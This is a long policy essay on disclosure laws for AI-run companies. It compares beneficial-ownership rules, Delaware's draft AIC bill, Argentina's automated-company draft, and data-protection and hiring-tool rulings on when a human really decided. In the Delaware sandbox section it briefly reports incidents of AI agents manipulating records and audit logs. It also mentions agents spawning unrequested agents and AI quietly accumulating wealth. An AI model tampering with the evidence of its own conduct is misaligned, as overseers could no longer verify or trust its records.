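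Outside researchers have found questions of this kind hard to settle even with unusual access. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report. It concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. A disclosure form resembles such a survey, but it has only one respondent, who has a reason to prefer one answer.

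METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. The assessment was about speed rather than control, but these researchers could see internal evidence that no company registry receives, and Anthropic was cooperating.

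### Whether a human always stands behind the company

Financial regulators have faced a version of this problem. To fight money laundering and tax evasion, they want to know each company's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) sets out the steps banks follow. They first look for anyone with 25% of the shares. If they find nobody, or doubt that this person is the beneficial owner, they look for someone who controls the company by other means. If that fails too, they record a senior manager.

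The bank's search for Firm B ends at the first step, with the director who owns all the shares. If nobody owned a company and only software controlled it, the search would go to the last step, and the bank would record the name of whichever human held the title of manager, even though it had found no person who owned or controlled the company.

Knobel's article for the Tax Justice Network argues that AI-controlled firms may soon exist. A founder with no technical background who simply pays for an AI service and lets it run the company has no actual influence over the company's decisions. In Knobel's view, he could not reasonably count as the beneficial owner on the basis of control, though the law might name him anyway because he holds the shares. Even that approach fails if somebody asks an AI to make money and the AI decides by itself to set up companies, because that person may own nothing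 in them.

The opposing view is that some human always stands behind the company, and that investigators can find that person if they look hard enough. One of Knobel's own examples supports this view. In it, a man called John makes two companies own each other, much as in one of Bayern's workarounds. No human appears in the ownership chain, but John still runs the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the decisions. Most companies without a visible owner probably have someone like John behind them. Fagan also gives a legal argument for this view. As long as an AI can be traced to its originator, property law can give the originator what the AI produces. This is the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. Fagan adds that owners today usually identify themselves anyway, because they want the profits.

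The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan cites, doubts that this covers everything. AI agents can create further agents that nobody asked for, and Cowen suggests that nobody owns those. Fagan replies that the law could assign them an owner, if necessary the first person to take custody of them. That would be a good reason to expect courts to find an owner for most AI systems, but a court-appointed owner did not control the system before being appointed.

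The opposing view is correct about Firm B but does not help, because an authority can know who is behind the company without knowing whether he reads the recommendations.

Knobel's remedy is to look for benefit as well as control. Colombia, for instance, already considers the right to receive dividends when it defines a beneficial owner. Registries would then need data on assets, bank accounts and payments, which would help them find people who profit from companies they do not formally own. The test works less well for a company that pays nobody. If an AI system accumulated money in an LLC without members and reinvested all of it, there would be no dividends to trace. This is close to what people fear when they worry about AI quietly building up wealth. Knobel later proposed in ACAMS Today that every company should have at least one verified human who is liable for it, a requirement Firm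 B would already meet.

### Leaving the line to the courts

A lawyer might find this search for a sharp boundary misguided, because legal rules can work well enough with vague terms. US securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, contracts or any other means. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the US Supreme Court defined "employee" using about a dozen factors, none of them decisive, such as who supplies the tools, who sets the hours and how the worker gets paid. Some cases are still hard to decide, but the category remains in use.

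Courts could treat "AI-controlled" in the same way. They could ask who set the system's goals, who drafted the proposals, how long the director spent on them, whether she ever refused one, and whether she could run the business without the software. They could give more weight to a merger than to the price of a saucepan, and look at a whole year instead of one day. On the facts in this example, a judge would have little trouble placing Firm A and Firm B on opposite sides of the line.

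Legal theorists call this kind of norm a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, as opposed to a rule, such as a speed limit. Louis Kaplow's article *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, so a rule takes more work to write and less to apply. With a standard, a judge settles much of the content afterwards, in each case. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be better for situations that come up often, because the work of writing them is spread over many uses. This suggests using a rule for annual filings, which number in the millions each year.

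A judge applying a standard also needs facts about the particular company and someone with a reason to bring them to court. Employment disputes usually have both. A delivery driver classed as a contractor knows who sets his hours, and he may want overtime pay or a pension. In the United States, he can also ask the tax authority to determine his status. In Firm B, only the director knows that nobody reads the recommendations, and he is also the sole shareholder. Customers who receive their saucepans and suppliers who are paid have no reason to ask who chose the price.

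A form could still require the director himself to apply the standard and state whether an AI controls his company. But the vaguer the question, the less anyone could rely on his signed answer. He could sincerely answer "no" because he can switch the system off or because he chose its goals, and a prosecutor would then struggle to prove that he knew the answer was false. A precise question, such as whether he opened each recommendation before approving it, would make a lie easier to prove, but he could truthfully answer "yes" after opening all 200 without reading any of them.

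Beneficial ownership rules suggest how lawmakers tend to define control when companies must report it. According to Knobel's *Beneficial ownership definitions*, most definitions rely on ownership thresholds or voting rights, even though people can control a company without holding any shares. A percentage of shares is easy to enter on a form and check against a register, but there is no comparable unit for a director's attention.

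## Proposed laws that would make AI-run companies declare themselves

Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws that would put AI control of a company into a public filing, while an Ohio bill would instead bar AI systems from serving as company officers. Delaware's draft would create a new kind of company, the AIC, which could operate only within a supervised trial. Argentina's would label companies of any kind that can run without staff. Both drafts rely on companies to describe themselves, so their effect depends largely on how they define an AI-run company and who would have a reason to admit to being one.

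### What an AIC would put on record

Delaware's proposal, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June 2026. A subcommittee of the state's AI Commission produced it, and Spotlight Delaware names the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz as its principal drafter. Nobody has introduced it yet. In late October, Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, said the full commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). A month later, the draft was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027, according to the law firm Fasken's commentary *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

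The draft would open a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which selected firms operate under supervision and may be exempt from some state rules. A Delaware company that wanted to test a business run by AI would apply to a committee chaired by the Secretary of State. If the committee accepted the application, the company would form an AIC, become its only member (owner), and have up to 24 months for the test. The sandbox would last 30 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment.

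The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts to implement "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The member designates an AI agent as the AIC's manager, so no human holds that office.

The certificate of formation must contain exactly six items: the company's name, the member's name, the registered office, the registered agent, a reasonably detailed statement of purpose, and a statement that an AI agent manages the company's affairs and conducts its business. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC". A reader could therefore learn more about an AIC than about an ordinary LLC, whose certificate can omit every owner and manager, but would not learn which software runs the company or how often anyone looks at the software's work. The operating agreement must summarise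 the AI agent's structure, abilities and training, but the draft does not require the company to file it.

Whoever signs a filing affirms under penalty of perjury that the information in it is accurate. Someone who loses money by relying on an inaccurate filing can recover damages, but only from a person who knew of the inaccuracy when the company filed it. A member who later learns that the certificate was wrong, or has become wrong, must promptly correct it.

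The internal records must cover much more than the filings. The manager and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. For the sandbox, "record" includes everything the AI agent receives as input or creates as output, and the participant must keep the business records of the test for at least two years after leaving. The sandbox's administrator can ask to see them at any time. The draft exempts them from the state's public-records law, so the public cannot see them, but the administrator may share them with other agencies, foreign regulators or a grand jury.

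Suppose Firm A and Firm B each entered the sandbox and formed an AIC to run the shop, with their directors acting for the member. An administrator who asked for one month's records would get all 200 recommendations and the data behind them, which no tax office receives from an ordinary company. If both directors kept approving the recommendations, each file would also contain 200 signed approvals, since an approval is an action.

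The signed records would also fail to distinguish the two firms if their directors stopped approving decisions and only monitored the system. Firm A's director would read every log entry, find nothing wrong and do nothing, while Firm B's would read none of them. Neither would leave a signed record, because the draft requires one only when a director acts, and a director who carefully supervises a good system rarely needs to.

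The AI agent would also write much of the evidence about itself. Fasken notes that recent incidents in which agents manipulated records and audit logs have led people to ask how officials could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. The application addresses part of this concern by requiring a sworn statement in which the applicant acknowledges that it has the technical and operational ability to shut the agent down. Firm B's director could truthfully swear to that, which would show that he has a veto but not that he would notice a reason to use it.

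### What business partners would learn

An AIC would have to disclose seven things before dealing with a business partner, or counterparty:

- the name and contact details of the sandbox participant, the company behind the AIC;
- the participant's registration number;
- that the state has authorised the test, and that the participant and the AIC have protection from liability;
- that Delaware does not endorse the test;
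- that the test is temporary, and when it should end;
- how to complain to the administrator or the Attorney General;
- that any dispute will go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court.

None of these disclosures states outright that an AI agent runs the company. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, announced the proposal in *Fortune*. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) lists several of the disclosures accurately but also claims that counterparties will know they are dealing with an "autonomous entity". Fasken lists the same point as a mandatory disclosure.

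Most counterparties would probably work out that the company was run by AI, because its name would include "AIC" and the third disclosure refers to an "innovation", which the draft defines as using an AI agent to conduct business in a novel manner. But a supplier who had never heard of an AIC would have to look up two definitions to find this out. The committee can require further disclosures, so it could easily add one plain sentence saying that the company is run by AI.

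Other accounts also describe safeguards that are missing from the June text. Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the AI agent's logs. Fasken describes limits encoded into the AI, which the AI must check before it acts. The committee could still impose either safeguard, by rule or as a condition of admission. Delaware Public Media also reports that AICs could not offer financial services, whereas the text excludes only banking. The difference matters to people who worry about AI systems building up money, because an AIC could invest or trade for its own account without violating the draft's exclusion of banking.

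An AIC may test its business only with counterparties, which must be companies or other legal entities. It could not sell a saucepan to a household, so a household would never receive the disclosures. To enter the sandbox, Firm A and Firm B would have to supply restaurants and shops instead.

### Whether a member may approve everything

Firm A's director might want to adopt the new legal form while still approving every recommendation herself. Whether she could do this depends on what the phrase "without routine human supervision or intervention" describes.

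The definition of an AI agent could describe the software's abilities, covering any system able to pursue its goals unsupervised, even if a cautious owner chose to supervise it. Parts of the draft fit this reading. The member may read any of the company's records, may change the agent's abilities and training, and owes the company a duty of care, which would be hard to fulfil without ever looking at the agent's work. Firm A and Firm B could then both honestly sign the certificate, and its statement that an AI agent manages the company would not show whether a human is supervising the agent.

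The phrase could also describe how the company uses the software. On that reading, someone who approves 200 recommendations a month intervenes routinely, so the system would not count as an AI agent and Firm A's AIC would have no manager. The member would have to designate another AI agent within 30 days and run the company itself in the meantime. If the AIC went 30 consecutive days without an AI agent, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it. The director would have to supervise less or give up the AIC form, because the statement about AI management is compulsory and she could not solve the problem by correcting the certificate.

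Delaware's officials probably do not want this. Governor Matt Meyer has said that the state should "make sure we have some human control over the technology", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Yet the phrase is in the definition on which the form depends, and the draft does not state how much supervision is too much.

Firm B is harder to place on this second reading. Its director supervises nothing, but he clicks "approve" 200 times, and no order goes out until he does. If an intervention is any step the software has to wait for, he intervenes as routinely as Firm A's director, and both companies fall outside the definition. If it is a step that might change the result, only Firm A falls outside. Both firms' signed approvals would look the same, so an official would need to know how each director reached them.

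### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's proposal is Article 14 of the *Ley General de Sociedades*, a preliminary draft of a new general companies law by the national executive (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional). The wording of the bill may differ. The article defines an automated company (*sociedad automatizada*) as a company of any type that operates through autonomous algorithmic systems or AI agents, without requiring employees or "human resources" for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare that it is automated in its statute, the founding document it registers, and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

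The statute would go into a digital file that anyone can consult for free. The file excludes accounting, financial and business information, so a reader could see the label but not check it against a payroll. A company of one of the usual limited-liability types would also have to publish the names of the people on its management body when it formed. An automated company could therefore declare that it needs no human resources while naming human directors.

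How the article treats Firm A and Firm B depends on whether a director counts as a "human resource". If the phrase means staff, both firms are automated companies, because neither employs anyone. If it includes directors, a firm's status depends on whether its ordinary operation requires them. Firm A's director would probably say that hers does. Firm B's orders also wait for the director's click, but only because somebody configured the software that way, and he could remove the step in an afternoon without changing any order. The test would then depend on what the company could do without him. That is closer to measuring real authority than a headcount is, but a registry clerk could not determine it from a statute.

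Unlike Delaware's form, the Argentine label does not look optional. A company that meets the definition "will be considered" automated, whether or not it applied. But Article 14 itself sets no penalty for leaving out the label, and Article 2 weakens the requirement further. It lets members override the law's provisions by agreement unless those provisions are mandatory, requires mandatory provisions to be read narrowly, and treats a provision as optional when its status is in doubt. Registries may not issue resolutions that restrict the law or add conditions to it. A registry that suspected a company of leaving out the label might therefore have trouble demanding proof that the company needed people.

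Another part of the draft forbids front men, people who lend their names as partners on behalf of someone hidden, and gives them unlimited liability. This rule would not apply to Firm B's director, although he lends his name to decisions made by software. It deals with false names, and his is correct because he owns the shares, receives the profits and has no other person behind him.

In August 2026 the government announced a change that would require automated companies to have accountable humans. This should make it easier to find someone responsible for the damage an AI system causes. It would do little to show whether a human or an AI makes a company's decisions, because Firm B would already comply. Firm B would also comply with Knobel's similar proposal.

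| Public record | Ordinary Delaware LLC | Delaware AIC | Argentine automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's name | May be missing | Yes | Yes |
| Human managers' names | May be missing | None exist | Yes, for the usual limited-liability types |
| Statement that AI runs the business | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label in the company's name | No | Yes | Yes |
| How closely a human supervises | No | No | No |

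### Who would come forward

The Delaware draft does not require an AI-run company to become an AIC. Firm B can remain an ordinary corporation with a human director and leave its certificate, tax return and annual report unchanged. Only a company that falsely declares AI management risks perjury, and a company that never forms an AIC makes no such declaration.

The reward for declaring is protection from liability, which Zeberkiewicz described to Spotlight Delaware as the incentive to enter the sandbox. It is not obvious how much this adds, because owning an LLC does not by itself make someone liable for its debts, and The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* says the AIC offers the same kind of limited liability as a traditional company. The draft does add some protection when a plaintiff argues that the company was only its owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. If the AIC was adequately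 capitalised at the time, neither argument would be enough on its own to make the owner pay.

"Adequately capitalised" means, among other things, that the company's assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and that it holds at least that amount in cash or near-cash. The member must add capital when it runs short. The protection ends if the member used the AIC for fraud or for a violation of law that the member knew or should have known about, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose.

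The AIC form may appeal most to riskier businesses. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and tying it up costs a company $5,000 a year in lost profit. An AIC also pays an annual tax of $1,000, compared with $300 for an LLC, so the form costs about $5,700 a year more, not counting the application or record-keeping. A kitchenware business might face a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $500,000 judgment that an AIC would block and an LLC would not. That protection is worth $500 a year on average, so the business would not become an AIC. A business whose AI agent negotiates large shipping contracts might face a 1 in 20 chance each year of a $2 million judgment. The protection is worth $100,000 a year to that business, so it would have reason to declare itself.

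State Representative Frank Burns raised a related objection, telling Delaware Public Media that the protection would "encourage riskier models to be used". The committee could reject applicants with riskier models, and the subcommittee behind the draft wants the sandbox to admit companies that will help Delawareans. But a strict committee would leave even fewer companies on the register.

An investigator who found no "AIC" entry for a company in the register would therefore learn almost nothing about how it was run. Delaware has more than two million companies. Suppose 20,000 of them, or 1%, were run like Firm B, and 100 of those moved their business into AICs. The chance that a company outside the sandbox was run this way would fall from 1% to 0.995%.

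Buyers can sometimes become suspicious of a company's silence even when no law requires it to speak. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this happens when sellers can prove the quality of their goods. The best sellers disclose it, buyers assume that the rest are worse, and so the next best disclose too, until only the worst stay silent. Companies with attentive directors might start the same process by advertising that humans supervise their AI. But this works only if buyers can verify the claims, and Firm B could advertise the same thing without its customers being able to tell the difference.

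The incentives in Argentina are even weaker. An automated company must cover damage done by its AI systems from its own assets, but any company must cover its debts that way, and the draft already limits members' liability in nearly all types of company. A firm might want "Automatizada" in its name to impress investors. A firm that expected the word to worry its bank could try to avoid the label by hiring a part-time packer and arguing that its ordinary operation requires him.

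### The argument over a named form

Supporters of the AIC argue that AI agents are already doing business and that a recognised legal form would make at least some of that business "legible to law", as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez put it. It would also give an injured party somebody to sue, with capital set aside to pay. Supporters do not claim that it would catch companies that prefer to stay hidden. But they think a ban would fail, and that without a lawful way to operate in the United States, the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, similarly argues that technology companies will use AI agents regardless, and that at present no party is clearly accountable for what goes wrong.

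This argument is reasonable for the companies that do enter. Officials would have the owner's name, a defined purpose, a pool of capital and a full record of what the AI agent received and produced. These records might also help with companies outside the sandbox. An investigator looking at 200 approvals without an override needs to know how often the AI's recommendations are flawed, and the sandbox could supply estimates of that rate for similar systems. However, the estimates would come from companies that volunteered and knew the state might inspect them, and the public would see only what the committee chose to report.

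The supporters' premise also explains why most companies could ignore the new form. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite an earlier essay by Nay in *Science*, which found no clear legal obstacle in several states to an AI agent running a company alone. LoPucki had started from the same possibility, citing Bayern. If an ordinary LLC is enough, the AIC is useful only to those who want its additional features.

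Critics focus on that addition. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the idea was "a solution in search of a problem" and that he worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez says the aim is to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone.

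Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, another law professor, doubts whether the form would give owners the protection they expect. Her doubt weakens Hoffman's and Baker's, because unreliable protection is less dangerous than generous protection. A company advised that the AIC might not protect it would also have even less reason to register and accept the capital requirement and inspections.

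Christopher Bruner, who teaches business law at the University of Georgia, is more concerned with what happens after an AI-run company causes harm. He told WHYY that the proposal has no overarching plan for dealing with the consequences, and that nobody outside the administration really knows which companies the committee would admit. His objection is strong because the draft leaves so much to later decisions. It doesn't set the minimum capital or the contents of the periodic reports, and applicants can ask for an exemption from almost any state rule, though the agency that administers the rule can refuse.

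The dispute reached Congress in October, when James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Meyer that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies help write rules that keep out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Meyer dismissed the letter's timing, five days before an election, as political.

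Comer also complained that Delaware promised transparency about AI decisions while explaining little about its own partnership with Norm Ai. This complaint is about how the state made the proposal, and a more open process could produce the same text. But Delaware also has a financial interest in the outcome. Company taxes and fees bring in about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new form would be a "huge benefit". Earning money from each AIC would give the state some reason to make the form attractive, which may conflict with close inspection.

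### What public companies tell investors

Securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public in the United States to describe its business, its main risks and anything else the disclosure rules cover, whether people or AI run it. When the Investor Advisory Committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looked at AI disclosure in December 2025, no item on the standard list named AI, but a company had to discuss it if it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

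The committee, which advises the SEC but cannot make rules, recommended three additions. Companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe how the board oversees its use, if at all, and report how they use AI and what effects it has, where these are material. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, objected that existing principles already cover AI and that the agency should resist writing special rules for every new development.

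Shareholders have made similar requests directly to companies. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted for the technology. The proposal failed, with a little over a third of the votes.

The recommendation on how companies use AI comes closest to addressing who decides. A retailer might have to disclose that software sets its prices, so an investor would learn that its pricing decisions start with an AI. But the retailer could add "subject to management approval", which would be literally true whether its managers worked like Firm A's director or Firm B's. A report on board oversight has the same limit, because it would describe committees and procedures.

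False statements about AI lead to penalties and orders, but the known cases mostly involve companies that exaggerated their automation. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated the need for humans to take orders, when most orders needed human help. Investigators can check a claim like that because the people who handle orders have to be paid, and payments leave records. Firm B would make the opposite false claim, that a human was at work when none was, and its director's salary and his 200 approvals would both support it.

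Even the recommended rules would reach only companies with public investors, so neither Firm A nor Firm B would ever file the report.

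## Laws that already ask whether a human really decided

Neither Delaware's draft nor Argentina's states how much a human must do before a decision counts as theirs. Data-protection and employment laws have had to set that threshold for decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan or closing a driver's account. Courts, researchers and auditors have since examined several of these laws, so there is some evidence of how such thresholds work in practice.

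Most of the 200 recommendations to Firm A and Firm B would fall outside these laws, because setting the price of a saucepan is not a decision about a person. But suppose these laws applied to both firms, and one recommendation was to drop a freelance photographer who earns most of her income from the firm. Firm A's director looks through the photographer's work, compares the sales of the products she photographed, and approves. Firm B's director approves without opening the recommendation.

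### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can also demand meaningful information about the system's logic.

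The word "solely" seems to make Article 22 easy to avoid. If one human click were enough to stop a decision from counting as solely automated, the article would apply to neither Firm A nor Firm B.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

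The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low, so the score played a determining role. The CJEU also saw a risk of circumvention. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score to the applicant, and the lender would not have the information to do so.

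The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, which placed the decision at a stage where no human took part. The court could therefore rule without examining whether the banks' loan officers genuinely reviewed the scores. It relied instead on how regularly the outcome followed the score, which an outsider can measure given enough cases.

That approach would catch Firm B, but it might also catch Firm A, since neither director overrode any of the 200 recommendations. Firm A's director could reply that the judgment does not apply to her, because the Court was concerned about circumvention in a three-party arrangement, whereas her firm both runs the software and makes the final decision.

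### What Uber could not show

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human reviewers had really taken part in decisions about drivers. On 4 April 2023 it issued three linked judgments in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

Uber said its software only flagged suspicious activity. A specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and at least two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The district court accepted this explanation in 2021. The process Uber described involves more human review than many companies could claim, and certainly more than Firm B could.

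The appeal court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that there had been no personal contact with the drivers and that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. The decisions were therefore solely automated under Article 22, and Uber had to explain them to the drivers.

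Ola's case raised less doubt about human involvement. In 2021 the district court found that Ola's system deducted money from drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid, with no sign that a human intervened first. The drivers' lawyer told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers to be subject to automated decision-making under Article 22.

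The burden of proof mattered in the Uber case. Under the GDPR, a company that decides how and why to use personal data must be able to show that it complies, as the CJEU repeated in SCHUFA. Once the drivers disputed that the review was real, the gaps in Uber's evidence counted against the company. In a prosecution for a false tax declaration, by contrast, the state would have to prove that the director knew the declaration was untrue.

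This burden would be awkward for Firm B if the photographer sued. Its director could show that he had approved dropping her, but if a judge asked why, he would have to invent a reason or repeat the software's. Firm A's director could say which pictures she had looked at and which sales figures had worried her.

But her documents might be no better than his. If she kept no notes and never spoke to the photographer, she too would have only an approval to show, and she could lose despite having done the work. Firm B's director could improve his position by phoning the photographer for two minutes before clicking "approve" and by keeping proof of his ten years in retail. Personal contact and qualifications are reasonable signs of a real review, but a company can supply both without anyone reading the recommendation. Placing the burden of proof on the company makes it harder for Firm B to win,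 but it also leads to some wrong findings against companies like Firm A.

The drivers waited more than two years between the district court's ruling and the appeal. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the information they were due, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, the union that supported the case.

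### Two tests in one British statute

Article 22 remains in force in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the conditions under which companies may automate decisions, but its text would keep "solely" as the test. Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new provisions took full effect on 5 February 2026.

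For most organisations, the Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations listing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

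The same section of the Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated under this test only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Firm B's director has such an opportunity 200 times a month, so he would count as a human decision-maker under it, but probably not under the general test.

The looser test concerns formal authority, so an inspector could apply it by checking whether the software waits for somebody's approval. The general test comes closer to real authority, so the inspector would also need to know what the person did before approving. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's local-government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, states that review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely, meaningful and competent. A time stamp can help show that a review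 was timely, and a training record can help show that the reviewer was competent, but neither proves the review was meaningful. The data-protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The Act also reduced the legal risk of admitting that a decision was automated. Britain used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions. It now generally allows them with safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Firm B could lawfully drop the photographer without any human review if it told her about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

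The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that this removes an existing right for all decisions except those that use sensitive data. That is a loss for the photographer, but a company has less reason to invent human involvement to avoid a notice and a complaints procedure than to avoid a ban. It still has some reason, because only companies that class their decisions as automated have to send the notice. If Firm B wrongly claims that a human decided, the photographer may never learn that she could contest the decision.

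### What California's reviewer has to do

California's regulations describe the human's task in more detail. They apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology to make a significant decision about a consumer, including decisions about work for independent contractors. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. Consumers gain the right to information about the technology and, with exceptions, the right to opt out of it. The underlying privacy law covers only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, so small shops like Firm A and Firm B would in reality be exempt.

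A technology falls within the definition if it replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. The latter means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the requirements for involvement, under which the human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
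- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Firm A's director meets all three requirements. Firm B's director has the authority because he owns the company, and he may be an expert at interpreting such recommendations. He fails only because he does not review them, and review is the hardest of the three requirements to prove from records. A business can document knowledge with a training certificate and authority with a job description, but careful review may leave no document.

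Earlier drafts avoided this difficulty by covering more systems. In 2023 the state's privacy agency proposed to include any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* reports that by November 2024 the agency had narrowed this to systems that replaced human decision-making or were a "key factor" in it. Both firms' systems would have qualified under the November draft, and an inspector might have confirmed this from the workflow alone.

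Businesses complained that California's earlier definition of automated decision-making technology could cover spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The complaint was fair, since a spreadsheet can be a key factor in a decision. But the narrower definition, which the state approved in September 2025, makes coverage depend on how the reviewer uses the output. The state will generally have to prove violations, because consumers cannot sue under these rules.

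The CPPA refused a request to put AI back into the definition, explaining in *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules already apply to "any technology" that does the job. Nobody therefore has to decide whether a program with fixed rules is AI, a question that a definition of "AI-controlled firm" would raise.

The table applies each test to the decision to drop the photographer.

| Test | Would it catch Firm A? | Would it catch Firm B? | Most useful evidence |
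|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA, if it extends to one company | Possibly | Yes | How often outcomes follow the output |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Only if the director cannot prove her review | Yes, unless its records mislead the court | Reviewer's knowledge, contact with the person affected |
| UK, general test | No | Probably | What the director did before approving |
| UK, intelligence services' test | No | No | Whether the software waits for a human |
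| California, 2024 draft | Yes | Yes | Whether the output was a key factor |
| California, final rules | No | Yes | Whether the director analysed the output |

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to make companies publish information based on whether a human really decided. It applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results online. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

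The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies judge for themselves whether they meet this definition.

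Suppose Firm A and Firm B each hired a packer from an AI system's ranked list of applicants. Firm B's director takes the top name without reading further, so the law covers him. Firm A's director also considers experience and references, so the law covers her only if she gives the ranking more weight than either one. She may not know whether she does. If she usually chooses the top-ranked applicant, she could sincerely name any of the three criteria as the most important, and no outsider could show that she was wrong.

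*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers had published audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample of 391 employers consisted mainly of those that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus some leading internship providers. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct omissions. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

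These numbers do not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers the law covered. If it covered only the 14 New York advertisers that posted audits, every covered employer in that group posted one. If it covered half of the 267, about one in ten did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody can tell from a missing document whether a company broke the law or was never subject to it.

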